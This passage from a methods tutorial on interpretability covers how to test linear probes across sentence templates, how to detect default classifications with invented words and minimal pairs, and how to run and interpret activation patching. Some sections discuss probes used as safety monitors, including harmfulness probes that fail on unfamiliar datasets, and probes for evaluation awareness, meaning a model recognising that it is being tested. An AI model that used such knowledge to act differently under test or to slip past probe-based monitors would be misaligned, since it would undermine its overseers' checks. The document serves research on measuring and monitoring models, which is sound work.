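When a probe fails in a new template, the representation may still be present. In the simplest case, the template adds the same vector *t* to the activation of every noun, which moves every score by *w* · *t*. As in the earlier example with six nouns, accuracy can then fall to chance while the AUROC stays the same. The researcher can check this by setting a new cut-off with the 140 training nouns in the new template and testing it on the 100 new nouns. If accuracy recovers, the direction generalises even though the original cut-off does not. This is still a problem if the probe is to serve as a monitor, because it may be used on wordings for which nobody has set a cut-off.

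If the AUROC is also poor, the next step is to train a new probe on the 140 training nouns in the failed template and test it on the 100 new nouns. The figures in this table are invented.

| Frozen probe, accuracy | Frozen probe, AUROC | New probe, AUROC | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.97 | 0.98 | The cut-off has shifted |
| 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.98 | The order has reversed, perhaps because the probe tracks the coming answer |
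| 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.97 | A linear probe can decode the property, but along a different direction |
| 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.53 | A linear probe cannot decode the property at this layer and position |

A different direction can mean that the network encodes the property differently in the new wording, or that the training templates were so alike that *w* mixed the property with some other feature of those sentences. To tell these apart, the researcher trains one probe on many templates and tests it on others that are still unseen. If that probe works, a shared direction exists and the original training set was too narrow to isolate it. The angle between the two probes' directions is weaker evidence, because logistic regression can tilt them. Any template used for this retraining no longer counts as unseen.

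When a new probe fails as well, the property may still be decodable at another layer or position, or by a non-linear probe. The model's own answers can help show whether it has the information. Ding and Zhang built sets of stories that state the same observed probabilities but differ in what happens when someone intervenes. When they trained their probe without these sets, it recognised a direct cause in only 8.3% of the stories that had one, while the model answered all of those stories correctly. The network had the information, but the probe failed to transfer.

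### When wording and stimulus change together

Wording can also cause a drop in probe performance that seems to have another cause. In *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?*, Brzezinka (2026) trained probes on Bielik, a family of Polish language models, to separate famous names from invented ones. The dataset had 42 famous and 42 invented names for each of four categories: athletes, writers, musicians and cities. Probes trained on one category of people worked almost perfectly on the other two, with AUROCs from 0.985 to 0.998. Transfer between people and cities was clearly worse in three of the four models. The lowest AUROC was 0.637, for a probe trained on cities and tested on athletes.

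The questions about people began *Kim jest* ("Who is"), while the questions about cities began *Czym jest* ("What is"). Because the wording changed along with the subject, the result doesn't by itself show that these models represent familiar places and familiar people differently.

Brzezinka therefore asked about writers and cities again, beginning both questions with *Co wiesz o* ("What do you know about"). Probes trained on writers now scored 0.999 to 1.000 on cities in all four models, so the wording had caused the drop in that direction. Probes trained on cities scored lower on writers, with 0.978 in the smallest model and 0.816 in the largest. The lowest scores in the original experiment also came from probes trained on cities, so the wording may only partly explain them. Brzezinka suggests that activations for places vary less, which would make a probe trained on them less general,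 but has not tested this.

The repeated experiment used the same opening in training and testing, so it shows that familiarity transfers from one kind of name to another when the wording stays the same. A template test would keep the kind of name fixed and change the wording, for example by training on writers after *Kim jest* and testing on writers after *Co wiesz o*. The Bielik results report the larger of the AUROC and 1 minus the AUROC, which gives a perfect score to a probe that ranks every name backwards. A template test should report the AUROC itself, because a reversal is one of the most important results to detect in a transfer test.

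### Harmfulness, evaluation awareness and format

Format is a particular risk when the two classes come from different sources. Harmful requests often come from datasets of attacks and harmless ones from collections of ordinary instructions, so a probe can score well by using format to distinguish the sources.

*False Sense of Security* (2025) tested probes for harmful requests in Gemma-3-4b-it on datasets they had not been trained on. The table gives the percentage that each probe classified correctly.

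| Source of harmful training requests | Ordinary test set | Dolly (harmless) | HarmBench (harmful) | AdvBench (harmful) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTailsEval | 99.6 | 84.6 | 29.5 | 34.2 |
| ForbiddenQuestions | 98.8 | 90.6 | 7.5 | 11.9 |

A shifted cut-off alone would not explain the second row. The ForbiddenQuestions probe classified 9.4% of the harmless Dolly requests as harmful, but only 7.5% of the harmful HarmBench requests. If the harmful requests still tended to score higher, the probe would have flagged more of them at any cut-off. The BeaverTailsEval probe flagged 15.4% of Dolly and 29.5% of HarmBench, so its scores still separated harmful from harmless requests to some extent. Both probes classified most unfamiliar requests as harmless, as they would if "harmless" were their default, although a shifted cut-off could also contribute. The new datasets also differ in topic, so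 the result does not show how much of the failure comes from wording.

The paper also proposes comparing the probes with Naive Bayes, a simple classifier that here relies on short sequences of words. The reasoning is that if the probes detected harmfulness itself, they should do much better than a classifier limited to surface patterns. Similar scores would give reason to suspect that the probes also rely on surface patterns, but wouldn't prove it, because two classifiers can both score near 100% on an easy dataset while relying on different things.

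Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, raises the same issue because benchmark questions tend to have a rigid layout and real users tend to write casually. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) varies a prompt's format separately from whether it is a benchmark question or a user request.

| | Evaluation | Ordinary use |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark format | Standard benchmark questions | User requests rewritten as benchmark questions |
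| Casual format | Opening turns from MuTual, a dialogue dataset | User requests as written |

Scores should be similar within each column if the probe detects evaluation, and within each row if it detects format. The casual evaluation cell is the hardest to interpret because the opening turn of a dialogue may contain no sign that it belongs to a test, so a model that treats it as an ordinary conversation has not clearly made a mistake.

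Format can also be legitimate evidence of testing. A model may infer from a multiple-choice layout that it is probably being tested, and a probe that correctly detects this inference will respond to format. A change in score with layout is therefore not enough to dismiss the probe. The mixed cells are most informative when the prompt also contains clear evidence of its purpose, so that a model with a real representation of testing can use something other than layout.

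*Probe-Rewrite-Evaluate* (2025) applies an existing evaluation-awareness probe, unchanged, to benchmark prompts rewritten in the style of ordinary users. Claude Sonnet 3.5 writes seven versions of each prompt, and the workflow keeps the one the probe scores as most like ordinary use. This selection makes sense for producing realistic prompts, but it would exaggerate the effect of wording in a template test, which should average the scores of all seven versions instead. Even if the scores varied only by chance, the best of seven would be about 1.35 standard deviations above the mean.

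Researchers can also try removing format differences from the training data. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) builds its probe from 16 pairs of prompts matched for task, style, length and topic. One prompt in each pair reads like a request for help, and the other refers to a benchmark or test. The paper argues that this makes the probe unlikely to capture unrelated features. The matching does rule out layout as the main difference between the classes, but a probe could still learn to detect words such as "benchmark", just as an emotion probe could learn to detect the names of emotions. The test data should also match in format. The paper tests the probe on real user conversations from WildChat and school maths problems from GSM8K, so comparing the two reintroduces the difference in format.

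### A probe that transfers to freer text

In *Polar probe linearly decodes semantic structures from LLMs*, Diego-Simón, Orhan and colleagues (2026) report a more successful transfer. They gave language models descriptions such as "The ball is left of the plane. The ball is below the shirt." Their polar probe is a linear map from the activations for each object to points in a smaller space. The distance between two points indicates whether the objects are directly related, and the direction from one to the other indicates the relation, such as "left of" or "below". In new scenes, the rank correlation between the distances in this space and the true distances reached about 0.80 in the middle layers of Llama-3-8B, but stayed close to zero in a randomly initialised copy of the network.

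They then removed the introductory instructions, which lowered the scores slightly. New phrases for the relations, such as "rightward of" instead of "to the right of", lowered them a little further. New object names caused a much larger drop, though the scores remained well above chance. Here the probe depended more on the stimuli than on the wording, and holding out only templates would not have revealed this.

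Finally, Diego-Simón and colleagues took probes trained on the controlled spatial sentences and tested them on freer descriptions written by a language model, including versions in Italian, Spanish and French. The probes did substantially better than chance and better than the same method on an untrained network. This is good evidence that a fixed linear map can still work when the syntax or language changes. The training data may have helped, since each of the 30 training scenes had 20 different descriptions, with the order of the sentences and objects shuffled.

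Every description ended with a list of the objects in a fixed order, and the probe used the activations from that list. This kept the probe from using the tendency of related objects to appear close together in the description. But it also meant that the probe always read the objects with the same kind of text around them, so the result does not show whether the probe works when their position changes.

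### A default can pass in every template

If the living-things probe passes in all eight templates, the researcher can say that one fixed direction separates animals from tools across wordings like those sampled. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate among such templates is 31%. The original result is then less likely to have depended on a particular sentence.

Passing this test does not make default routing any less likely. If the wording does not affect the signal in the one-sided code described earlier, the probe will classify 98% of each class correctly in every template. Testing 800 templates instead of eight would lower the bound to 0.4% but still not show whether the network detects anything about tools. A signal for animals alone would also pass, since an otter is an animal in any sentence.

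## Testing the probe on neutral, invented and minimally changed stimuli

Detecting a default requires stimuli for which the competing accounts make different predictions. The earlier table of predictions used plants, pebbles and invented words, and a full test adds a few more sets.

| Stimulus set | Examples | Main use |
|---|---|---|
| Invented words | "blicket" | Finding where items with no evidence fall |
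| A third category | Plants, pebbles | Separating "living" from "animal" and "non-living" from "tool" |
| Unfamiliar members | "okapi", "spokeshave" | Checking whether weakly recognised items drift towards the default |
| Graded cases | Humans, corals, ferns, viruses | Finding out what the score rises and falls with |
| Minimal pairs | "crane" in a marsh or on a building site | Changing the property while keeping the noun |

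### Where an item falls between the two classes

An invented word classified as non-living may have scored just below the cut-off or exactly like a tool. The researcher should therefore report where its score lies between the two class averages:

*p* = (*s* − mean B) / (mean A − mean B)

Here *s* is the item's score, A is animals and B is tools. *p* is 1 for an item that scores like the average animal and 0 for one that scores like the average tool, and it can fall outside this range. The averages should come from held-out nouns in the same template, because a probe often separates its own training nouns too widely. Any constant added to every score, including *b*, cancels out, which removes the earlier concern that invented words come out as non-living only because of the cut-off.

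Suppose the living-things study gives these results.

| Items | Average score | *p* | Classified as living |
|---|---|---|---|
| New animals | 3.0 | 1.00 | 98 of 100 |
| New tools | −3.0 | 0.00 | 2 of 100 |
| Plants | −1.1 | 0.32 | 22 of 100 |
| Pebbles, clouds and similar | −2.8 | 0.03 | 3 of 100 |
| Invented words | −2.9 | 0.02 | 2 of 100 |

The invented words score almost the same as tools, which fits a default to "non-living". If the network had evidence for both classes, we would expect them to score near 0.5. In the simple model used earlier, individual nouns vary around their average with a standard deviation of about 0.24 on this scale. The average of a few invented words could therefore be misleading, but the average of 100 independent ones has a standard error of 0.024.

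The researcher should also plot the individual values. The 22 plants classified as living could mean that all plants have a weak signal, or that about 21 score like animals and the rest like tools. In the second case, the average *p* would be about 0.21 and the values would form two separate peaks. The observed average of 0.32 fits a weak signal better. An average of 0.5 for invented words could hide a similar split, with half scoring like animals and half like tools.

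### Unusual inputs can land anywhere

Training chooses *w* to separate animals from tools and does not constrain how other inputs score. Invented words differ from the training nouns in ways unrelated to being alive, since they are unfamiliar and the model usually splits them into several tokens. If these differences add a vector *u* to the activations, they shift the scores by *w* · *u*, which could be large. With evidence for both classes, invented words should have a *p* of 0.5, but a shift of −0.5 would move them to 0, where a default would also put them.

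One way to separate these explanations is to define the invented word first: "A blicket is a kind of bird. She drew the blicket." In another version, a blicket is a kind of hammer.

| Account | No definition | Kind of bird | Kind of hammer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default to non-living | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Evidence for both classes, with scores shifted by −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | −0.5 |

This only works if the model uses the definition, which is plausible for recent models. In *Linguistic Productivity in Large Language Models* (2026), three recent models sorted invented verbs into two classes from context sentences without error. The probe might also respond to the word "bird" itself, so the researcher should check that the score for "kettle" stays low in "A blicket is a kind of bird. She drew the kettle."

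Truth probes can confidently label items outside their training classes. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, tested 16 open models on statements such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate", in which both names are invented. They added a calibration step that withholds a label unless the score is typical of exactly one class. Even so, probes trained only on true and false statements often labelled the invented ones true or false. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad take this as a sign that the probes rely on spurious correlates. That may be right, but a probe that tracks truth well for real places could make the same mistake, because its training included no invented ones.

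### Why one kind of neutral item is not enough

Two sets of items can behave differently even if both lack evidence. Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025), in *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, compared statements about fictional places, such as Bikini Bottom, with statements about invented ones in 21 models. They relabelled one group as true, retrained a truth probe, and counted how many real truths the new probe no longer accepted. They also ran a version that put the relabelled statements in the prompt. Invented statements generally caused the probe to lose more real truths than fictional ones did, especially in the prompt version, where it often lost more than half.

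Their controls included random vectors with the same statistics as real activations. In the living-things study, random vectors centred on the overall average would have an average *p* of 0.5 if the two classes were the same size, because a linear probe's average score is the score of the average activation. An intermediate *p* is therefore weak evidence that the network has checked for evidence of both classes and detected none. The researcher should compare invented words with vague real words such as "item", and with fictional names whose class the story doesn't specify. A default to the tool class is much better supported if all of them score like tools.

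Invented words also need checking for hidden evidence. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad generated names from three-letter sequences in real ones, then removed those that a drug-name recogniser accepted or that closely matched a web search result. This left 243 of 500 invented drug names. Remaining names such as "Alostat" still look like drug names, and words generated from a list of animals might look like animal names in the same way. *Words that make SENSE* (2026) reports that, for every sensory or motor association studied, at least 12 invented words scored above 0.5 in a model built on BERT, an older language model.

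People who don't know the hypothesis can rate the words and help remove suggestive ones. The researcher should not remove words because the model under test classifies them as non-living, since that would remove the evidence that the model defaults to that label.

### New nouns in a word-learning study

A test on a hundred invented words can also amount to a single observation. In *Exemplar Retrieval Without Overhypothesis Induction*, Cacioli (2026) tested whether small transformers would learn, as children do, that object names generally go with shapes. The models were trained on artificial sentences in which each kind of object had a fixed shape but varied in colour and texture. In the largest models, a probe identified which of ten shapes belonged to a trained noun 99.2% of the time, compared with 11.5% for shuffled labels. But when the models had to choose between two shape words for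 a new noun, they were right only 50–52% of the time.

This contrast is less informative than it looks. The models had no information about the new noun's shape, so even a model that had learned the general rule would have had to guess. A follow-up test gave the models one example first. The correct shape word rose from an average rank of 5.65 to 4.28, but it rose almost as far, to 4.33, when the question was about a different new noun, so the example had helped without linking the shape to the noun.

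The activations for different new nouns were almost identical, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.999, compared with 0.728 for trained nouns. Cacioli traced this to the new nouns' input vectors, which training had never updated. Replacing them with vectors from trained nouns lowered the similarity to 0.735. The problem should be smaller in a large language model, where an invented word usually consists of pieces that also occur in real words. The researcher should still measure how much the activations differ between invented words.

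Another condition fixed texture instead of shape for some nouns. When one of these nouns appeared without its usual sentence frame, the models chose the correct word only 14–24% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing. Cacioli suggests that the models may have defaulted to shape words or matched sentence frames without learning which group a noun belonged to.

The probe's 99.2% score shows that the activations vary with the shape of trained nouns, but as Cacioli points out, it doesn't show that the models use this information when they process new nouns.

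### Third categories and graded cases

A researcher can give neutral items their own class instead of placing them on the line between two classes. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad trained separate probes for "true", "false" and "neither", and found that the directions for true and false were not opposites. They conclude that models do not encode truth and falsehood symmetrically.

The angle between the directions is weak evidence for that. With difference-of-means probes and classes of equal size, the directions are exactly opposite if the average "neither" statement lies anywhere on the line between the other two averages, including at the "false" average, where a default would put it. If the three averages form an equilateral triangle, the cosine is −0.5, even though true and false are symmetrical. The angle therefore cannot detect a default, while *p* can. The "neither" probe may also just detect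 unfamiliar names, because every statement in its class contains invented ones.

In *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026) used a similar three-way probe to measure how stable a model's support for a statement is when another statement comes before it. In the 12 models they tested, the score for the statement alone typically accounted for less than half of the variation in this stability. Two items with the same *p* in one sentence may therefore have different values in another, which is a reason to measure *p* in several templates. If the researcher trains a probe on invented words as a third class, those words can no longer be used as a held-out test of the default.

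Graded cases can show that the researcher has misnamed the property the probe tracks. Linguists often place nouns on an animacy scale that runs from humans through imaginary beings, animals and plants to inanimate things. If the probe tracks being alive, ferns should score about as high as otters, and dragons are a doubtful case. If it tracks animacy, dragons should score well above ferns. The researcher can also compare animals that stay in one place, such as corals and barnacles, with non-living things that move, such as robots and rivers, to tell a signal for animals from one for movement.

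### Changing the property and keeping the words

A minimal pair changes the property and as little else as possible. Replacing "otter" with "kettle" changes the whole word, so an ambiguous noun works better, as in "In the marsh, she photographed the crane" and "On the building site, she photographed the crane." The context comes before "crane", so it can affect the activation at the noun.

The probe's score, *p*, might change because of the word "marsh" even if the network interprets "crane" the same way. A second noun, such as "kettle", provides a control. Suppose *p* for "crane" is 0.85 in the marsh and 0.15 on the building site, while *p* for "kettle" is 0.12 in the marsh and 0.04 on the building site. The score changes by 0.70 for "crane" and 0.08 for "kettle", so 0.62 of the change for "crane" depends on the noun's meaning. The researcher should repeat this with many nouns and contexts,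 because one pair could differ in some other way.

Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle (2026), in *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models*, built a large set of pairs by changing one verb. "The victim was examined by the" calls for a person, while "The victim was blinded by the" is more likely to continue with a thing. They crossed many verbs within each topic and kept the 81.5% of pairs that another language model rated as plausible. Their animate words all referred to people, so the pairs test the contrast between people and inanimate causes, not biological life. For the main analysis, they also kept only pairs on which the model under study made the intended distinction, between 45% and 50% in each model. A probe test should also include the pairs on which the model failed to make the distinction, or it will overstate how generally the activation varies with the property.

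### Testing for correlates

The probe should also not respond to properties that merely accompany the target. Li and Kim (2026), in *Linear Representations of Grammaticality in Neural Language Models*, predicted that if the 25 language models they studied represent grammaticality, a probe trained on one kind of grammatical error should work on other kinds, but not on differences in plausibility, truth or vividness. They counted a probe as successful if it beat probes trained on shuffled labels by a statistically significant margin of at least five percentage points.

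On average, 55.9% of probes transferred from one grammatical dataset to another. Only 11.2% transferred from grammar to the other properties, and 11.5% in the opposite direction. This supports the claim that the signal is mostly specific to grammar, although the strict prediction was that no probes would transfer between grammar and the other properties. Probes counted as successful can also have modest accuracy. In the five strongest models, they averaged about 67% on English. When a probe fails to transfer, the researcher should check that a probe trained directly on the other property works. If it doesn't, the first probe may have failed because the network has no signal for that property.

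Li and Kim also tried to break specific correlations. Grammatical sentences tend to be more probable, so they trained probes on improbable grammatical sentences and probable ungrammatical ones. Accuracy fell by at most 3.2 points in any model. Probes trained on plausible sentences lost only about one point of accuracy on average when every test sentence was implausible. As a control, they probed the word just before the one that makes a sentence ungrammatical and found no signal beyond noise.

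Finally, they removed the correlates from the probe's direction. If *v* is the average activation of plausible sentences minus that of implausible ones, the adjusted direction is

*w*′ = *w* − (*w* · *v* / *v* · *v*) *v*

With *w*′, plausible and implausible sentences get the same average score. The adjusted probes classified grammar almost as well as before, while removing directions learned from other grammatical errors reduced them to chance. These results are good evidence that the activations vary with grammaticality itself, at least in the larger models. Li and Kim have not yet tested sentences made of invented words.

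In the living-things study, *v* could be the average difference between common and rare nouns of the same class. A simpler check is to compare the values of *p* for common and rare tools, which should be about the same.

### A probe for what a model prefers

The forum post *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like* describes a probe that predicts which tasks the language model Gemma-3-27B will choose. Its predictions correlated at 0.86 with the preferences inferred from the model's choices, and at 0.82 on topics absent from training. But the probe could be purely descriptive, detecting features such as "this is a maths problem" that happen to go with preferred tasks. An evaluative probe would track the preference itself, so its score should change when a new context changes the model's preference for the same task.

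The author therefore added instructions such as "You hate cheese" and measured how the probe's score and the model's choices changed for each task. For tasks on the topic mentioned, the two changes correlated at 0.95. A finer test used ten-sentence biographies that differed in only one sentence, which expressed either liking or dislike for a topic. In 36 of 40 comparisons, the task on that topic had the largest difference in probe score out of 50 tasks, and in the other four it had the second largest.

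These results rule out a probe that detects only the type of task, but not one that detects whether the prompt has said something favourable about the topic. Personas that imply preferences less directly are a harder test. The correlation between the probe's scores and the persona's preferences was 0.73 for a lover of beauty and 0.38 for a villain, but −0.16 for a sadist whose favourite tasks were harmful requests. A probe trained on the villain's preferences reached 0.68 on the sadist's, so the activations contained information about the sadist's preferences that the original direction did not capture. The evidence supports the claim that this direction follows many changes in preference, but not that it represents preference in every role.

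Even perfect tracking would show only what the activation varies with, because these stimuli change the activation only by changing the input. The author also added the probe's direction to the activations for one task and subtracted it for the other. This changed the model's choices by about 17% on pairs where the model had no firm preference, while random directions had almost no effect. This is some evidence that the model uses the direction, but the effect is modest and the author calls the causal evidence weak.

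## Patching activations one stimulus at a time

The tests so far have changed the text and recorded how the probe's score changed. Activation patching instead copies an activation from one run of the network, the donor run, into another and measures the effect on the model's answer. It can therefore provide evidence that the model uses the information the probe detects, which the probe's score cannot. It can also help detect a default if the researcher compares several kinds of donor run and looks at each stimulus separately.

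### Running a patch

In the living-things study, the prompt could be "She drew the otter. Is it a living thing? Answer yes or no." The outcome is the logit difference, the score for "yes" minus the score for "no".

1. Choose a recipient and a donor. Here the recipient is the otter prompt, and the donor is the same prompt with "kettle".
2. Run the model on both and store the donor's activations. Suppose the logit difference is +4.0 for the otter and −4.0 for the kettle.
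3. Align the token positions, so that the noun in one prompt corresponds to the noun in the other.
4. Run the recipient again, replacing the activation at the noun in one layer with the donor's. The later layers then continue from the altered activation.
5. Record the new logit difference, say −3.2.

To check the code, the researcher should also patch the otter's own activation into the otter prompt, which should leave the result at +4.0.

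Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) stress in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that a patch reveals only processing that depends on a difference between the two prompts. The otter and kettle prompts differ in whether the noun names an animal or a tool, and perhaps also in how common the noun is. The question is the same in both, so patching between them would not reveal the parts of the network that recognise a question about living things.

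Alignment is harder when words have different numbers of tokens. For example, "otter" may be one token and "blicket" three. Researchers usually patch the noun's last token, but if the recipient noun has several tokens, the model can still use the earlier ones. One-token recipient nouns avoid this problem. Punctuation can also shift positions. In the rhyming study described earlier, Ma and Rui found the rhyme word one position before the line break in Qwen and Llama but two positions before it in Gemma, which handles the comma differently.

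The choice of layer matters because information moves between tokens. If the full stop after "otter" already contains information about the noun by layer 10, replacing the noun's activation at layer 20 leaves that copy intact. In Gemma-3-27B, Ma and Rui found that patching the rhyme word worked well in early layers but lost most of its effect around layer 30, just as patching the line break began to work. A researcher who patched at only one layer could have wrongly concluded that one of the two positions was irrelevant.

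### Recovery and raw change

To compare pairs with different starting points, researchers often calculate

recovery = (patched − recipient) / (donor − recipient)

where each term is a logit difference. A recovery of 0 means that the patch changed nothing, and 1 means that it moved the output all the way to the donor's. For the otter and kettle, recovery is (−3.2 − 4.0) / (−4.0 − 4.0) = 0.90. Values below 0 or above 1 are possible.

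Recovery becomes unreliable when donor and recipient give nearly the same output, because the formula divides by the difference between them. Suppose the recipient has a logit difference of +4.0 and the donor, "beaver", has +4.2. A patched result of +4.1 gives a recovery of 0.50 and a result of +4.6 gives 3.0, though the raw changes are only +0.1 and +0.6. For same-class donors, the researcher should report the raw change, and it is simplest to report it for every donor alongside recovery.

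### How the corruption and the metric change the result

Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, tested how much results depend on two choices that papers often treat as details. One is how to corrupt the prompt. They copied activations from a clean run into a corrupted one, and compared adding random noise to the input vectors of the key words with replacing those words with similar ones, such as "The Eiffel Tower" with "The Colosseum".

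On 145 pairs of factual prompts in GPT-2 XL, the effect of patching peaked clearly around layer 16 with noise, but not with word replacement. The highest effect was two to five times as large with noise. On some arithmetic tasks in another model, however, word replacement gave the sharper result.

Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise disrupts the network as well as removing information. They tested GPT-2 small on sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", which should continue with "Mary". Certain attention heads, components that move information between tokens, copy the correct name to the end. On clean prompts, these heads gave the correct name 0.58 of their attention on average. Under noise, they gave the two names 0.26 and 0.21. Restoring the heads that normally guide them gave a recovery of 1.04 after word replacement but only 0.49 after noise. Zhang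 and Nanda call this evidence tentative, but it is a good reason not to use noise as the "uninformative" stimulus in a test for defaults. As in the probe tests, the researcher should use vague real words such as "item" alongside invented ones.

The second choice was the metric. GPT-2 small has some heads that make the correct name less likely. In one corrupted condition, the correct name had an average probability of only 0.03, so patching could lower it by at most 0.03 on average. Using probability as the metric missed one of the two known heads of this kind, while using the logit difference found both. Zhang and Nanda therefore recommend word replacement and the logit difference, although they tested models of at most 6 billion parameters and patched only from clean runs into corrupted ones.

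Heimersheim and Nanda also prefer the logit difference, but warn that it can give a false positive. A patch that simply damages the model tends to make its scores more equal, which lowers the score of the answer it previously favoured. For example, if the otter prompt starts with 14 for "yes" and 10 for "no", a patch that leaves both at 11 moves the logit difference from +4 to 0, halfway to the kettle prompt's value, even though "no" gains only one point. Reporting the two scores separately shows that most of the change came from the three-point fall in "yes".

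### Reporting every pair

Suppose a researcher patches a tool's activation into prompts about 20 animals. Mean recovery is 0.5 if recovery is 1.0 for ten animals and 0.0 for the other ten, but also if it is 0.5 for all 20. In the first case, the site may be decisive for some animals, perhaps the mammals, and irrelevant for the rest, while in the second it carries part of what matters for every animal. A standard error would not make this difference clear, so the paper should plot or list the result for each pair.

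The 63% rate that Ma and Rui reported for Gemma-3-27B is an average over five pairs of couplets, with 20 completions each. Rates for individual pairs ranged from 40% to 90%. Ma and Rui calculated a 95% interval of 48% to 78% by resampling whole pairs rather than single completions.

Some studies average activations before patching. *Causality ≠ Invariance* (2026) inserts the mean activation from many clean runs into a corrupted run, then averages the effects over all its datasets. This is a reasonable way to find components that matter across tasks. But a mean activation may not resemble the activation from any real stimulus, and the final average cannot show which stimuli the patch failed on.

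#### Patching in both directions

Putting a kettle's activation into an otter prompt tests whether the otter's activation was necessary for the answer "yes", and the reverse patch tests whether it is sufficient. Heimersheim and Nanda show that the two tests can give different results.

Suppose the network stores evidence of life at both the noun and the full stop, and answers "yes" if either position has it. Replacing only the noun's activation in the otter prompt doesn't change the answer, because the evidence at the full stop remains, but adding the otter's noun activation to the kettle prompt is enough to produce a "yes". If the network instead requires evidence at both positions, removing either copy from the otter prompt changes the answer, but adding only one to the kettle prompt does not.

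*PatchLens* (2026), which adapts these methods for non-experts, treats an unchanged output as a sign that the relevant information is elsewhere. That is often correct, but the output could also stay the same because the patched site held only one of two copies of the information, or one of several parts that work only together. In Gemma-3-27B, Ma and Rui saw almost no effect at the line break when they replaced the outputs of the one, two or three attention heads that attended most to the rhyme word. Replacing the top five changed the rhyme in 46% of completions.

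#### Several donors for each recipient

A single donor may be unusual. Suppose a researcher patches activations for five tools into the otter prompt and gets recoveries of 0.92, 0.88, 0.95, 0.91 and 0.10, the last from "ladder". If the researcher had used only "ladder", they would have counted the otter as a failure. If "ladder" also fails with other animals, the problem lies with that donor.

Using the same donors for every recipient makes this comparison possible. As with templates, the confidence interval should come from resampling whole recipients and whole donors, not individual patches.

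### Four donors for one recipient

To test for a default, the researcher patches four kinds of donor into the same recipient. If the recipient is an otter prompt, the donors are a tool, another animal, an invented word, and a tool in another template, such as "In the second photograph was the kettle." The table gives invented results for two kinds of network. The otter prompt starts at +4.0 in both.

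| Donor | Default to non-living: donor's own output | Default to non-living: change after patch | Evidence for both: donor's own output | Evidence for both: change after patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "kettle" | −4.0 | −7.2 | −4.0 | −7.2 |
| "beaver" | +4.2 | +0.1 | +4.2 | +0.1 |
| "blicket" | −3.8 | −7.1 | +0.2 | −3.7 |
| "kettle", another template | −3.6 | −6.8 | −3.6 | −6.8 |

In the first network, "blicket" has almost the same effect as "kettle". Removing the evidence that the otter is alive was enough to produce "no", so a default of "no" can explain the result, and nothing suggests that the kettle's activation added evidence of its own. In the second network, "blicket" moves the output only to about zero, while "kettle" moves it well into "no". The difference of 3.5 is the effect of what the kettle's activation carries besides the absence of evidence for life.

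The other two donors are controls. If "beaver" had lowered the logit difference by several points, the patch would be disrupting the prompt regardless of the donor's class. The "kettle" donor from another template shows whether the effect depends on its surrounding wording.

Recovery would hide the difference between the networks. When the denominator uses each donor's own output, the recoveries for "kettle" and "blicket" are 0.90 and 0.91 in the first network, and 0.90 and 0.97 in the second. Recovery for "blicket" is high in the second network, even though the change is half as large, because the patch moves the output almost all the way to the neutral value that "blicket" produces on its own. The comparison should use raw changes, or divide them all by the gap between the otter and the kettle. Dividing by that gap gives 0.90 and 0.89 for the first network, and 0.90 and 0.46 for the second.

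The roles should also be reversed, with the kettle as recipient. If the network defaults to non-living, an otter donor should change the output but "blicket" should not. If it has evidence for both classes, "blicket" should move the output about halfway towards living. If it detects tools and defaults to living, "blicket" should have the same effect as the otter, because either one removes the evidence for a tool.

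A model that answers "no" to "Is a blicket a living thing?" may be assigning the blicket to the non-living class by default, or it may answer "no" whenever it is uncertain. Asking "Is a blicket a non-living thing?" distinguishes these cases. The model should answer "yes" in the first case and still answer "no" in the second.

Failing to find a significant difference between "kettle" and "blicket" does not show that their effects are equal, particularly with few pairs. The researcher should decide beforehand how large a difference would matter, for example 1.0 on the logit scale. Suppose that across 20 animals, each averaged over several donors, the mean difference is −0.1 with a standard deviation of 0.8. The 95% interval runs from about −0.5 to +0.3. This excludes a difference of 1.0 in either direction, so the researcher can reasonably treat the effects as equal on average. The researcher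 should still report the individual differences, because a few tools may carry evidence that the others lack.

### When equal effects are uninformative

Equal effects can also arise when a tool's activation carries evidence but the output cannot reflect it. Suppose the network's evidence for life is +2 for an otter, 0 for a blicket and −2 for a kettle, and that later layers produce "yes" if the evidence exceeds 1 and "no" otherwise. The output is "no" (−4) for both the blicket and the kettle. Patching either one into the otter prompt therefore has the same effect, although the network has evidence about both classes.

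To get around this, the researcher can add other evidence for life to the prompt, such as "It eats fish." If that sentence adds 2, the blicket's total becomes 2 and the answer changes to "yes", while the kettle's total is 0 and the answer stays "no". In a network with no evidence about tools, both answers would change. This assumes the network adds the two kinds of evidence together, which may not be true. Even if it doesn't, a difference between the donors would still show that the kettle's activation carries something extra.

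The choice of metric can also hide differences between donors. If "yes" and "no" are the only possible answers, logit differences of −4 and −8 correspond to probabilities for "yes" of 1.8% and 0.03%. Donors that produced these two values would look nearly identical in probability and exactly identical in the share of answers that changed.

The other common problem is where the patch is applied. Once the network has applied its default, the activations for "kettle" and "blicket" may both encode "no". If so, copying either will have the same effect, whatever evidence the network used to reach that answer. The risk is greatest at the last token of the prompt, where the model is about to answer. *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026), which compares prompts containing cues about identity with neutral ones, patches only this token because the prompts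 may differ in length. This avoids having to match token positions across prompts, and it suits a study of which layers influence the response. In a test for defaults, it could make the donors equivalent just because of where the patch is applied.

Patching at the noun is safer in the otter prompt because the question comes later, so the activation cannot yet contain the answer. At later positions, the researcher can use a donor prompt with the question reversed, such as "She drew the kettle. Is it a non-living thing?", where the answer is "yes". If the patch carries the answer, the model will still answer "yes" to the otter prompt, but if it carries the kettle's class, the output should move towards "no".

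### Emotion donors

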